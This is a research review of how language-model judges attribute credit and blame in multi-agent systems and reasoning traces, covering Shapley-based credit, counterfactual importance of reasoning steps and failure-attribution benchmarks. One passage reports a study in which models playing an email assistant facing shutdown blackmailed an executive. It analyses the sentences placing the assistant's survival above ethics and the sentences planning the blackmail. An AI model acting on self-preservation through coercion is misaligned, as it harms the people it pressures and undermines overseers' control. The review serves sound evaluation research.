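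Lu and colleagues then tried three standard ways of improving GPT-5-mini as a judge on PlanCraft. One added a rubric about the counterfactual question and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another had the judge criticise and revise its first prediction, and the third took a majority vote over three variations of the prompt. In the hybrid team, all three raised the Spearman correlation from −0.08 to about 0.64. But they lowered R-squared from −2.16 to between −17 and −33, and in the decentralised team they made the ranking worse. Voting improved the ranking in three of the four structures, but it tripled the price.

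The most practical test is whether a developer who trusts the judge makes good decisions. When Lu and colleagues removed the agent that real ablation had identified as least useful, success stayed the same or improved in 12 of 16 combinations of task and team structure, but it fell in 11 of 16 when they removed the judge's choice instead. The judge did better when they repeated the experiment with teams built on other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its removal order and the effects of following it were generally similar to those of real ablation, differing most for independent agents on PlanCraft.

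### Asking which statements support the result

A judge may do better with a narrower question. Jiang and colleagues tested a method called SLIC, which asks a model which earlier statements each valuable part of the final output depends on. SLIC then calculates each agent's contribution from the answers instead of asking the model to estimate it.

They illustrate it with five agents. Agent A writes down a background fact and B supplies the key evidence. C rewrites B's evidence, D combines the fact and the evidence into a summary, and E uses B's evidence to produce the one statement that earns points. Working backwards from that statement, a model may find two sets of agents that could have produced it: B and E, or B, C and E. The second set contains the first, so C is unnecessary and the method drops the longer route. The statement exists only if B and E both take part. If $x_B$ and $x_E$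 are 1 when an agent is present and 0 when it is absent, this is

$$f = x_B x_E$$

B and E each get half the points, and the other three get none. A reader could easily have given C some credit for a rewrite that looked helpful.

The method can also deal with alternative routes. In a medical example, a diagnosis worth 10 points can come from A and B working together or from C alone, which gives

$$f = x_A x_B + x_C - x_A x_B x_C$$

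Each agent gets an equal share of the coefficient of every term it appears in. A and B therefore get 10 × (1/2 − 1/3), or about 1.7 points each, and C gets 10 × (1 − 1/3), or about 6.7. These are the formula's Shapley values, computed without rerunning the system.

#### The comparison with Shapley values

Jiang and colleagues tried SLIC on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a test set in which each answer is scored against a list of criteria. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and a model scored every combination of their outputs to obtain exact Shapley values. The alternatives were leave-one-out and a holistic judge, which estimated each agent's share of the contribution.

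| Method | Kendall's tau with the Shapley values | Total error in points | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judge | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.479 means the holistic judge ordered about 74% of agent pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Leave-one-out ordered about 79% correctly and SLIC about 91%. However, the holistic judge came closer to the right number of points than leave-one-out did, probably because its shares always add up to the full score and leave-one-out effects don't.

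With four agents, SLIC's tau fell to 0.665, compared with 0.499 for the holistic judge and 0.443 for leave-one-out. SLIC still had the highest tau, but its lead over the judge had halved.

SLIC's scores provably equal the Shapley values only if agents don't affect one another's work and the order of their contributions doesn't matter. Jiang and colleagues designed the workflow to meet those conditions, so it suits SLIC unusually well. In the invented system, the solver would write a different draft if the searcher were missing. Agents in this workflow don't react to one another that way, so neither SLIC nor the holistic judge had to account for such changes.

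The reference values may also be wrong, even though the arithmetic is exact, because the score being divided came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model acted as the holistic judge and traced the statements for SLIC, so if it made the same error on a criterion each time, the methods would agree with the reference even though both were wrong. Jiang and colleagues excluded the criteria on which the model's verdicts varied. This removes unstable errors, but consistent errors would remain.

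Some of SLIC's errors show how sensitive the tracing is to wording. One criterion, worth 7 points, required the answer to raise the possibility that a parasite had caused skin ulcers. Agent A called this a strong suspicion, and agent B stated it as the diagnosis. The scoring accepted either, so each agent deserved 3.5 points. But when the model traced the support, it classified B's definite wording as not expressing a possibility and gave A all 7 points.

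#### Checking the links and the scores by intervention

Jiang and colleagues also tested the traced links. For each of 160 links from four kinds of workflow, they removed the supporting statements from what an agent had read and ran that agent again. The dependent statement appeared in 96% of reruns with the original context but only 2% of reruns without the supporting statements. It still appeared in 96% when they rewrote the context without removing anything, so editing the context didn't cause the drop. This is good evidence that the links the model reports are usually real. The test doesn't measure how many links the model missed, and missed links also distort the credits, as in the parasite example.

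SLIC also estimated agents' contributions in the experiment with planted false statements and removals. The experiment covered meeting summaries, calculations from tables, legal rules and medical safety, with 50 cases and five agents for each. The average Spearman correlation between SLIC's estimates and the losses was 0.61 for weak corruption, 0.87 for both medium and strong corruption, and 0.81 for removal.

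These averages rest on very few numbers. For each kind of task, the correlation compares two average profiles of five agents. The fifth agent only passed the text along, so any sensible method would rank it last. Without it, the average correlation with removal drops from 0.81 to 0.65. On the medical tasks it drops from 0.67 to 0.40, the same as in the invented system.

In the medical workflow, the agents' shares of credit and damage also differ greatly in size. SLIC gave 22% of the credit to the agent that recommended the next step, but this agent caused 78% of the damage when the researchers removed each agent in turn. The agents that supplied the facts and assessed the risk got 39% and 38% of the credit but caused only 15% and 5% of the damage. Perhaps the later agent could infer much of their content from the case, while no other agent could replace its recommendation. The gap was even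 larger in a workflow whose last agent only merged and formatted the text, where that agent got almost no credit but corrupting it made the score collapse.

### Is a rough ranking good enough?

The best argument for judges is that they cost less than removing agents. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the judge's estimates for one round of leave-one-out cost $5 on document research, compared with about $1,900 for the real removals, and $2 on the office tasks, compared with $44. A developer who changes the system every week can't pay for full ablation each time, and even a poor ranking might show which agents to examine first.

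Narrow causal questions also seem to produce steadier answers than general impressions. *AgentWorld* (2026), a test of long collaborations between agents, has a judge decide whether each action contributed to success, yes or no. The resulting rankings change less with the choice of judge than rankings from direct scoring do. On 84 of these decisions, a person agreed with the judge about as strongly as two judges agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the judgments are reliable, but the person read the same record under the same instructions, and nobody removed the actions to see how the outcome would change.

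*MARS-RA* (2026) uses a model to compare agents and combines the comparisons into credits. It proves that the credits approach the true Shapley values if the model's preferences already follow those values, but it explicitly doesn't claim that this happens in practice. Experiments still have to establish whether a model's preferences follow the agents' contributions.

A developer who relies on a judge's rough ranking doesn't know how rough it is. Scores from the same kind of judge had a correlation above 0.9 with the effect of actually removing agents for one team and below zero for another, and nothing in the judge's output distinguished the two cases. Judges also did best where the answer was easiest to get without them. For example, a developer can see from the list of permissions that a programming team needs the only agent able to write code.

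A judge is therefore most useful for deciding which agents to try removing first. In a team of ten, a developer might test only the three agents with the lowest scores, which takes four versions of the system (the full team and one version without each of the three) instead of eleven. This saves money if removing them does no harm. If it does harm, the developer has lost the cost of three experiments but hasn't deployed a worse system. This approach misses useless agents that the judge overrates, such as a critic that writes well and changes nothing, so it makes sense to also test one or two agents chosen at random.

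A judge's score can differ from the ablation result without being wrong. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that deleting an agent changes what every later agent that reads its messages receives. Ablation therefore measures the value of having the agent at all, rather than the value of the particular message it wrote. A judge that gives the solver a low score for a careless draft may be right about the draft, even though the team would do much worse with no solver. Testing that score would require keeping the solver, replacing its draft with another it could have written, and continuing the run from there.

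## Do judges recognise the reasoning steps that change the answer?

Replacing one piece of text and continuing from there is easiest within a single model's written reasoning, because the researcher doesn't have to restore any tools or other agents. Many language models write dozens or hundreds of sentences before they answer. A researcher can cut this text off at any point, have the model finish it many times, and count the final answers to see how much a sentence affected them. The researcher can then check whether a judge could tell this from reading the reasoning.

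### Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen step

Measuring a step's effect on the answer takes two sets of continuations. One set starts just before the step, so the model writes something new in its place, and the other starts just after it. Suppose the original reasoning ended in the answer 19, and the model reaches 19 in 40 of 100 continuations that start before the step and in 85 of 100 that start after it. The step raised the probability of that answer by 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 33 to 57.

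Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare the two distributions of answers using the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_a p_{\text{before}}(a) \ln \frac{p_{\text{before}}(a)}{p_{\text{after}}(a)}$$

If all answers other than 19 count as one, the divergence in the example is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.85) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.15), or about 0.53.

This understates what the step does if the model often writes the same thing again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations whose new sentence, $T$, differs in meaning from the original sentence, $S$. They call the result counterfactual importance:

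$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\bigl[p(A' \mid T \not\approx S) \,\|\, p(A)\bigr]$$

$A'$ is the final answer after the replacement, and $A$ is the final answer after the original. Suppose 20 of the 100 continuations that start before the step begin by repeating its idea, and 17 of those 20 reach the answer 19. Only 23 of the other 80 reach it, or 29%. Leaving out the 20 that repeat the idea increases the gap from 45 to 56 points and the divergence from 0.53 to 0.80.

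Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 pieces of reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply a number that the answer depends on, even if the model would probably do that calculation anyway once it had chosen its plan.

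### Ideas that come back

A model may also write a different sentence at first and return to the deleted idea a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by regenerating the text each time the idea reappears. The number of times they have to do so before it stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

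$$\text{importance}^{++}(S) = D_{KL}\bigl[p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S \text{ for all later } j) \,\|\, p(A)\bigr]$$

In the example, suppose 30 of the 80 continuations return to the idea later, and 20 of those reach 19. Only 3 of the remaining 50 reach 19, so the gap is now 79 points. Some of that gap could be a selection effect, since a continuation that never returns to a good idea may have gone wrong for other reasons.

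Macar and colleagues used the method on four models that played a company's email assistant. The assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In the runs that led to blackmail, the models sometimes wrote that the assistant's survival came before ethics. These sentences disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), although a reader would naturally take them for the motive. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. On the simpler measure, all kinds of sentences had scored about equally.

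The source of the replacement text also affects the result. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the next few lines of reasoning showed no effect 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. The handwritten sentences also changed the blackmail rate much less. If an evaluator inserts an out-of-place sentence and sees no change, it may only be because the model ignores odd text.

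### Predicting a step's effect from the text

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested directly whether judges can pick out the steps that change the answer. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original final answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after the model adds step $a$. The advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which in the example is 0.85 − 0.40, or 0.45. Unlike the KL divergence, it shows whether a step made the original answer more or less likely, and it is unaffected by shifts among other answers. If a step leaves 19 at 40% but changes the probabilities of two other answers from 50% and 10% to 10% and 50%, the divergence is 0.64 and the advantage is 0.

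Reading a reasoning step may not be enough to tell whether it changes the answer. In one geometry solution, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again. This did not change the probability of the final answer. A more specific doubt in the same solution, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A," uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

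#### Finding the consequential steps

Du and colleagues generated 50 continuations from every step in thousands of solutions by small Qwen3 models. Even 50 is too few to compare neighbouring steps one pair at a time, because in the worst case such a comparison can reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 points. Detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 continuations at each step.

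They got around this by pooling continuations from several steps. Their method assumes that the probability stays level for several steps and then jumps, and uses an algorithm to find the jumps. Pooling a level stretch of 25 steps gives 1,250 continuations. A step counts as consequential if its jump has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 10 points and the data place the jump at exactly that step.

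Du and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether steps selected with one half passed again with the other. With pooling, 97% to 99% did, compared with 10% to 36% for the pairwise comparison. Pooling handles gradual change poorly. In simulations where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, it wrongly credited a single step 81% of the time. Signs of such climbs appeared in 4% to 13% of the real solutions, depending on the model.

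Only 1.8% of steps in the main test data were consequential. Solutions to harder problems were more likely to contain at least one consequential step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also finds that only a small subset of steps influences the answer.

#### How the judges did

The judges were four Qwen models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Each read the question, the correct answer, the whole solution and the step being judged, then estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned the same four models on measured probabilities from other solutions.

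Du and colleagues ranked the steps by each judge's predicted importance and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of selected steps that are consequential, averaged over shorter and longer selections from the top of the ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels are estimates. Du and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 0.6 by measuring how well half of the continuations predicted labels from the other half.

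The best prompted judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on new problems from the sets used for fine-tuning, which is about three times chance but only a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge scored at chance. When the prompt asked for the probability of the final answer at each step, so that the researchers could subtract one estimate from the next, judges of every size scored at chance.

Fine-tuning helped, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

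| Final answer | Fine-tuned judges' score | Ceiling | Precision in their top 0.5% of steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.28 to 0.30 | About 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.60 | About 0.6 |
| Right | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.72 |

In wrong solutions, the judges' most confident choices were about as accurate as the noise allowed. Some of these choices may have been easy, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer. In correct solutions, the fine-tuned judges were wrong about most of the steps they were most confident about. Du and colleagues consider correct solutions more interesting because they include the moments when a model discovers how to solve the problem.

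Larger fine-tuned judges were barely better than smaller ones, which suggests that the text contains little usable information about a step's advantage. But the prompted judges did improve with size, and none was among the strongest models available. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) tested stronger models on a related task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read a small model's reasoning and predicted how much removing each part of the prompt would change the small model's answer. Their predictions had Spearman correlations of 0.42 and 0.52 with the measured effects. A copy of the small model fine-tuned for this task reached 0.65.

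Even that success may depend little on reading the reasoning. In a test with another small model, the fine-tuned version scored 0.723 with the reasoning and 0.714 without it. It could have learned which parts of a problem usually matter instead.

People find this kind of question hard too. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a later sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But the test was about a later sentence rather than the final answer, and some of the correct choices look arbitrary, such as a remark about breaking the problem down step by step.

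### Detecting a step that does not follow

Judges do much better at judging whether a step makes sense. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step. They replaced one step from the middle of each solution with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the steps before it, for example by swapping an operator or a quantity.

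In the first test, the judge saw the solution up to the replaced step and had to decide whether that step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. Mittal and Arike ran both tests on the unchanged solutions as well, to count false alarms:

| Judge | Flagged the replaced step | Flagged the original step | Located the replaced step exactly | Found an error in an unchanged solution |
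|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faulty steps when told where to look, but it also rejected almost three in ten good ones. When given the whole solution, the judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the sound ones. They tended to place the error too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

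The judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still scored completeness at 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 on average. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when its input showed what was missing. All three judges date from 2025, and each test used a single prompt, so newer models or better prompts may improve the results.

### Why a logical gap is different from a lack of effect

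Mittal and Arike describe their first two tests as measuring causality, but the tests measure logic. They replaced a step and left every later step unchanged, including the final answer. They didn't regenerate the solution from the faulty step, so the results can't show whether the error would have changed the answer. A model continuing from a step with a wrong sign, for example, might notice the mistake two lines later and correct it.

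A perfectly logical step can also have no effect on the probability of success. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a long Boolean expression. If the model gets the answer right from any point in its reasoning, a step that evaluates one part of the expression has an advantage of zero, because the probability of success is 100% before and after it. The step may still be necessary, and the model could have failed if it had evaluated that part wrongly.

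Regenerating the text can hardly measure the effect of a step that the model almost always writes. If 99 of 100 continuations contain the same step, only one shows what happens without it.

In the geometry solution, the useful doubt about point A is a guess about where the error might be, not a deduction from the preceding lines. A judge looking for steps that follow logically has no reason to single it out, even though it almost determined the answer.

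A sentence's advantage also depends on which model is writing. The same sentence might let a weak model solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but add nothing for a strong model that would have solved it anyway.

### What a model's activations add

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, may reveal more about a step than the judge's verdict does. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues define importance by whether a step can be removed. They look for a short selection of steps that still leads the model to the correct answer at least four times out of five.

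Researchers ranked the reasoning steps in three ways and tried deleting them one at a time, starting with the least important. One ranking used the model's internal computations to estimate how much each step influenced later ones. Another came from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third was random. A good ranking should leave fewer steps. The internal ranking left 18% to 31% of the steps, the random ranking left 22% to 33%, and the judge's ranking left 31% to 43%.

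The judge did worse than the random ranking for all five models on both sets of problems. The procedures differed, since the random version tried to delete every step while the other two first discarded some steps as a group. But a judge that keeps any step that reads like part of a coherent argument could well keep steps the model doesn't need.

Nikankin and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise important steps from the model's activations as it processed each step, before it had written anything that used the step. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

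This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on examples and Gemini was not. Their labels also came from the method based on internal computations, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to check for circularity. They also left out steps that were hard to classify. A text classifier trained on the same examples did better than Gemini but worse than the probes, so training accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

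The text of the reasoning evidently carries information about which steps matter, because probes worked about as well on the activations of a different model that had only read the text. Judges may miss important steps partly because a model asked for a verdict in words doesn't use this signal in its activations. Developers can't probe a model's activations when a company offers it only through an online service.

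The result is also consistent with Du and colleagues' finding about fine-tuned judges. A step can be impossible to remove and still have no advantage, as in the true-or-false example, so the activations may reveal one kind of importance but not the other.

### From reasoning steps to messages between agents

Researchers can measure the effect of an agent's message in much the same way, by regenerating what comes after it. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) keeps the task and the earlier conversation fixed and measures how one message changes the receiving agent's answer. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) runs the same agents up to the point of delivery, then delivers the message, hides it, or replaces it with a neutral message in the same format. The neutral message helps separate the effect of the original message's content from the effect of receiving any message.

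Agents that use tools need more care because the evaluator has to restore their files and the rest of their environment before trying a different action. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this for programming agents by copying the environment at a chosen step. In 42% of 20,000 copies, a different valid action also led to success, so many actions were probably replaceable.

The judges' scores on reasoning steps don't apply directly to messages between agents, because most of these experiments used mathematics problems and small models, and a message is often much longer than a reasoning step. A message may also be easier to assess, since its author wrote it to inform another agent, but the recipient may ignore it, as often happened to correct critiques in the reviewed pipeline. There is still a risk that a deleted idea will return, in this case from another agent.

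Du and colleagues asked a small model to judge 100 personal disputes, with and without a sentence saying that an expert thought the person describing the dispute was not in the wrong. Adding the sentence reduced the number of responses with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15, although the reasoning was almost as long. An early opinion from one agent could likewise settle the answer, so that later discussion changes little.

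A message's advantage also differs from the value of having the agent, which ablation measures. Suppose the searcher in the invented system finds the bridge's opening year in 95 of 100 attempts. The solver is right 90% of the time with the year and 30% without it. Before the searcher writes, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87%. After it supplies the year, the chance is 90%, so the message has an advantage of only 3 points. Hiding the message would lower the chance of success by 60 points. The advantage is low because the searcher was almost certain to find the year, so it is no reason to remove the searcher.

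## Can judges find the agent or step that caused a failure?

In failure attribution, a judge reads the trace of a failed run and names the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This tells developers what to repair, but not necessarily what to remove. The solver in the invented system might make most of the decisive errors because it does most of the work, and removing it would still lower performance by 30 points.

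If $\tau$ is the failed run and $R(\tau, t)$ is the run that follows when someone corrects step $t$ and lets the system continue, the decisive error is at step

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{step } t \text{ is a mistake and } R(\tau, t) \text{ succeeds}\}$$

Suppose the searcher returns the opening year of another bridge with the same name, the solver copies it, and the critic approves the answer. The searcher made the decisive error, because the plan was sound and the final answer would probably have been right if the searcher had returned the correct year.

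This definition depends on a hypothetical run in which the mistake was corrected. Most labels come from people who read the trace and imagined that run. The definition also assumes that one correction is enough. If the searcher finds the wrong year and the solver also misreads the question, correcting either mistake alone may leave the answer wrong, in which case the run has no decisive error.

Many mistakes are harmless, so picking the first visible one is a poor way to find the cause of a failure. When *VERSE* (2026) planted single faults in agents' runs, only 35.7% of the runs failed as a result. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure 44% to 50% of the time, but faults in the context did so only 6.7% of the time.

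### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on this problem starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed traces. Of these, 126 come from agent teams assembled by software and average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built system and average about 52. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several people labelled the traces independently, initially disagreed on about 20% of the labels, and then settled their differences.

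The benchmark compares three ways of prompting a judge:

- whole trace: the judge reads everything and names an agent and a step in one reply;
- step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks the decisive error has occurred;
- binary search: the judge chooses the half of the trace that contains the error, then splits that half again until one step remains.

In the original tests, reading the whole trace was best for naming agents, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step was best for naming steps, at 14.2%. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, repeated the comparison on all 184 traces with newer models. The judges also received the correct answer to each task. Each cell gives the accuracy for agents, then for steps:

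| Prompting | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 60.3% / 17.4% | 61.4% / 9.8% |
| Step by step | 45.1% / 28.8% | 47.3% / 30.4% |
| Binary search | 41.3% / 7.1% | 51.6% / 28.3% |

Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step. An agent often acts many times, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. A judge that reads the whole trace can see who did what and which mistakes other agents repaired, but it has to pick one position out of a long text. If it reads one step at a time, it can focus on that step but can't see what happens later.

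A step-by-step judge must also get through every earlier step without a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it reaches a decisive error at step 20 only $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, of the time. A judge that uses binary search misses the error if it makes a single wrong choice. A trace of 52 steps takes about six choices, and a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all six right only 26% of the time.

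### What raised the scores

Some of the low step accuracy came from poor prompts. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the trace and added a short reminder of the instructions the human annotators had followed. These two changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built system's traces from 6% to 24%.

Luo and colleagues also tested more elaborate methods on the same 184 traces. A2P prompts the judge to infer a cause, imagine a correction and predict the outcome. CORRECT gives the judge patterns from past errors, and RAFFLES examines candidate steps over several rounds. CoLFA, Luo and colleagues' own method, works backwards from the final answer. It follows handoffs between agents and distinctive details, such as numbers, that recur in several messages. The judge sees the connected steps in detail and a brief overview of the rest.

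| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 60.3% / 17.4% | 61.4% / 9.8% | 65.8% / 28.3% |
| A2P | 60.9% / 37.5% | 62.0% / 40.8% | 66.3% / 43.5% |
| CORRECT | 57.1% / 41.3% | 60.9% / 44.6% | 66.3% / 42.9% |
| RAFFLES | 60.3% / 38.6% | 63.0% / 41.3% | 64.1% / 44.0% |
| CoLFA | 64.7% / 44.6% | 66.3% / 46.7% | 69.6% / 46.2% |

Step accuracy has improved much more than agent accuracy, but CoLFA's lead is small. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found the labelled step in only four more traces than RAFFLES.

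CoLFA keeps most of its improvement over the original whole-trace method even without selecting steps. When Luo and colleagues used CoLFA's prompt but showed the judge the full text of every step, accuracy was 37.0% with DeepSeek and 39.1% with GLM. Selecting and organising the text added 7.6 percentage points for each model and made the judge cheaper to run.

Long traces remain difficult. On LongRCA, a separate set of 1,140 traces that average 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step 22% to 24% of the time without access to the correct answers. It came within five steps 33% to 36% of the time.

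In *Who Broke the System?* by Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), a judge first proposes the agent and step that caused the failure. Several evaluators with different prompts then reread the trace, and each gives its own answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The method adds up the confidence for each answer and selects the one with the highest total. If one evaluator names step 4 with a confidence of 0.9 and two name step 7 with 0.6 and 0.5, step 7 wins with a total of 1.1.

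The researchers then fine-tune the judge on these assessments. They report better results than existing methods on Who&When, but say that neither the judge's first guess nor the evaluators' vote was accurate enough on its own. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have been essential. The evaluators also see the judge's guess before answering, so their opinions aren't fully independent.

As with reasoning steps, a model's activations can contain information about a failure that its answer lacks. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained probes to recognise the failing step from the activations of small models. On the shorter Who&When traces, a model with 7 billion parameters named the right step at most 14.3% of the time, while a probe on its activations found it 47.6% of the time.

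They then tried to get this information into the model's answer with a method called grafting. It finds the attention heads (components that control which earlier text a model draws on) that focus most reliably on the failing step, and uses their vote to adjust the heads that most influence the answer. This raised the same model's accuracy to 30.2%. The comparison again favours the methods trained on labelled examples.

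Zheng and colleagues also prompted much stronger models. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short traces, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the long ones, at 39.3%. Since these figures appear to cover only 63 short and 28 long traces, they can't be compared directly with CoLFA's results on all 184.

### What the trace leaves out

Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If a solver doesn't use the searcher's result, for example, the trace may not show whether the solver ignored it, which would be a mistake, or never received it, which would not. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a developer can't reliably identify the cause of the failure in at least 21% of the traces.

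Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with complete inputs, outputs and system settings. Their best method uses an agent that can search the trace and look up details. With the full record, it correctly named the agent that caused the failure 66% of the time and the step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Both tests used the same failures, so the drop is good evidence that missing information was a large part of the problem.

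The 30% doesn't mean that this method is worse than those with higher scores on Who&When, because the failures and the definition of the decisive error are different. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, Chen and colleagues blame that agent for missing it. In the bridge example, they would blame the critic for approving the wrong year, whereas the searcher would be at fault under the usual definition.

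### More than one defensible cause

Even people who use the same definition often choose different steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two agreed on 27.8%, and just one expert marked each of the remaining 56.1%.

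According to In and colleagues, much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the system should have solved the task. One expert may object that an agent wrote code before searching the web, while another considers that reasonable and blames a later step. If the only label comes from the first expert, a judge that agrees with the second gets no credit.

Their benchmark, MP-Bench, instead ranks steps by how many experts marked them. It combines several replies from a judge into another ranking, then compares the two using a standard measure of ranking quality:

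$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

In the simplest version, $g_i$ is the number of experts who marked the step that the judge ranked in position $i$. Dividing the judge's DCG by the DCG of a perfect ranking gives nDCG, a score between 0 and 1. Suppose three experts marked step 12, two marked step 20 and one marked step 31, but the judge ranks step 20 first, step 12 second and step 31 third. The judge's DCG is 4.39 and a perfect ranking's is 4.76, so its nDCG is 0.92. If step 12 were the only accepted answer, the judge's top choice would score 0.

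On long traces from a hand-built system, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58, compared with 0.24 for random choices. On short traces from automatically assembled teams, GPT-5.1 scored 0.81, compared with 0.42 for random choices. According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made models look bad at this task because they accepted only one cause for each failure.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine cases, the system had made several separate attempts, each with its own possible error. In seven, the reviewers couldn't find a clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one problem. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

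Ambiguous labels can't explain all of the judges' errors. Better prompts greatly improved scores on the same single labels, so judges had been missing causes that people could identify. A ranking score of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of diagnoses are right, and random choices score 0.42 on the same measure.

When experts disagree about which step caused a failure, a step that one of them marked could be a real cause, a harmless slip or that expert's own mistake. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that each marked step was a separate cause.

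### Labels from planted errors

Researchers can avoid human labels by causing the failure themselves. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the system continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only errors that turn success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed traces, each with a known error.

However, planted errors can be easy to recognise from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time. It couldn't compare that step with the task or other steps, yet it found the error in all 311 traces from one system and about 95% of 3,276 traces from another. GPT-4.1 found the error in only 58.8% of the 311 traces.

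Those 311 traces had another clue, because the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error. Judges fine-tuned on these traces were right at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

On a set of planted and natural errors, a similar word classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%. The classifier did better on planted errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but much worse on natural ones, 20.0% to 54.5%. A benchmark with only planted errors would therefore have ranked the classifier above GPT-4.1, which is the wrong order for a developer who needs to find natural errors.

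Training on planted errors can still help a model find natural ones. *AgenTracer* used planted errors and counterfactual replay to label training data for an 8-billion-parameter model, which then beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Simple rules can also predict the labels for natural failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. In most of these customer-service failures, the agent gave up too soon, and the convention was to label the point where it stopped.

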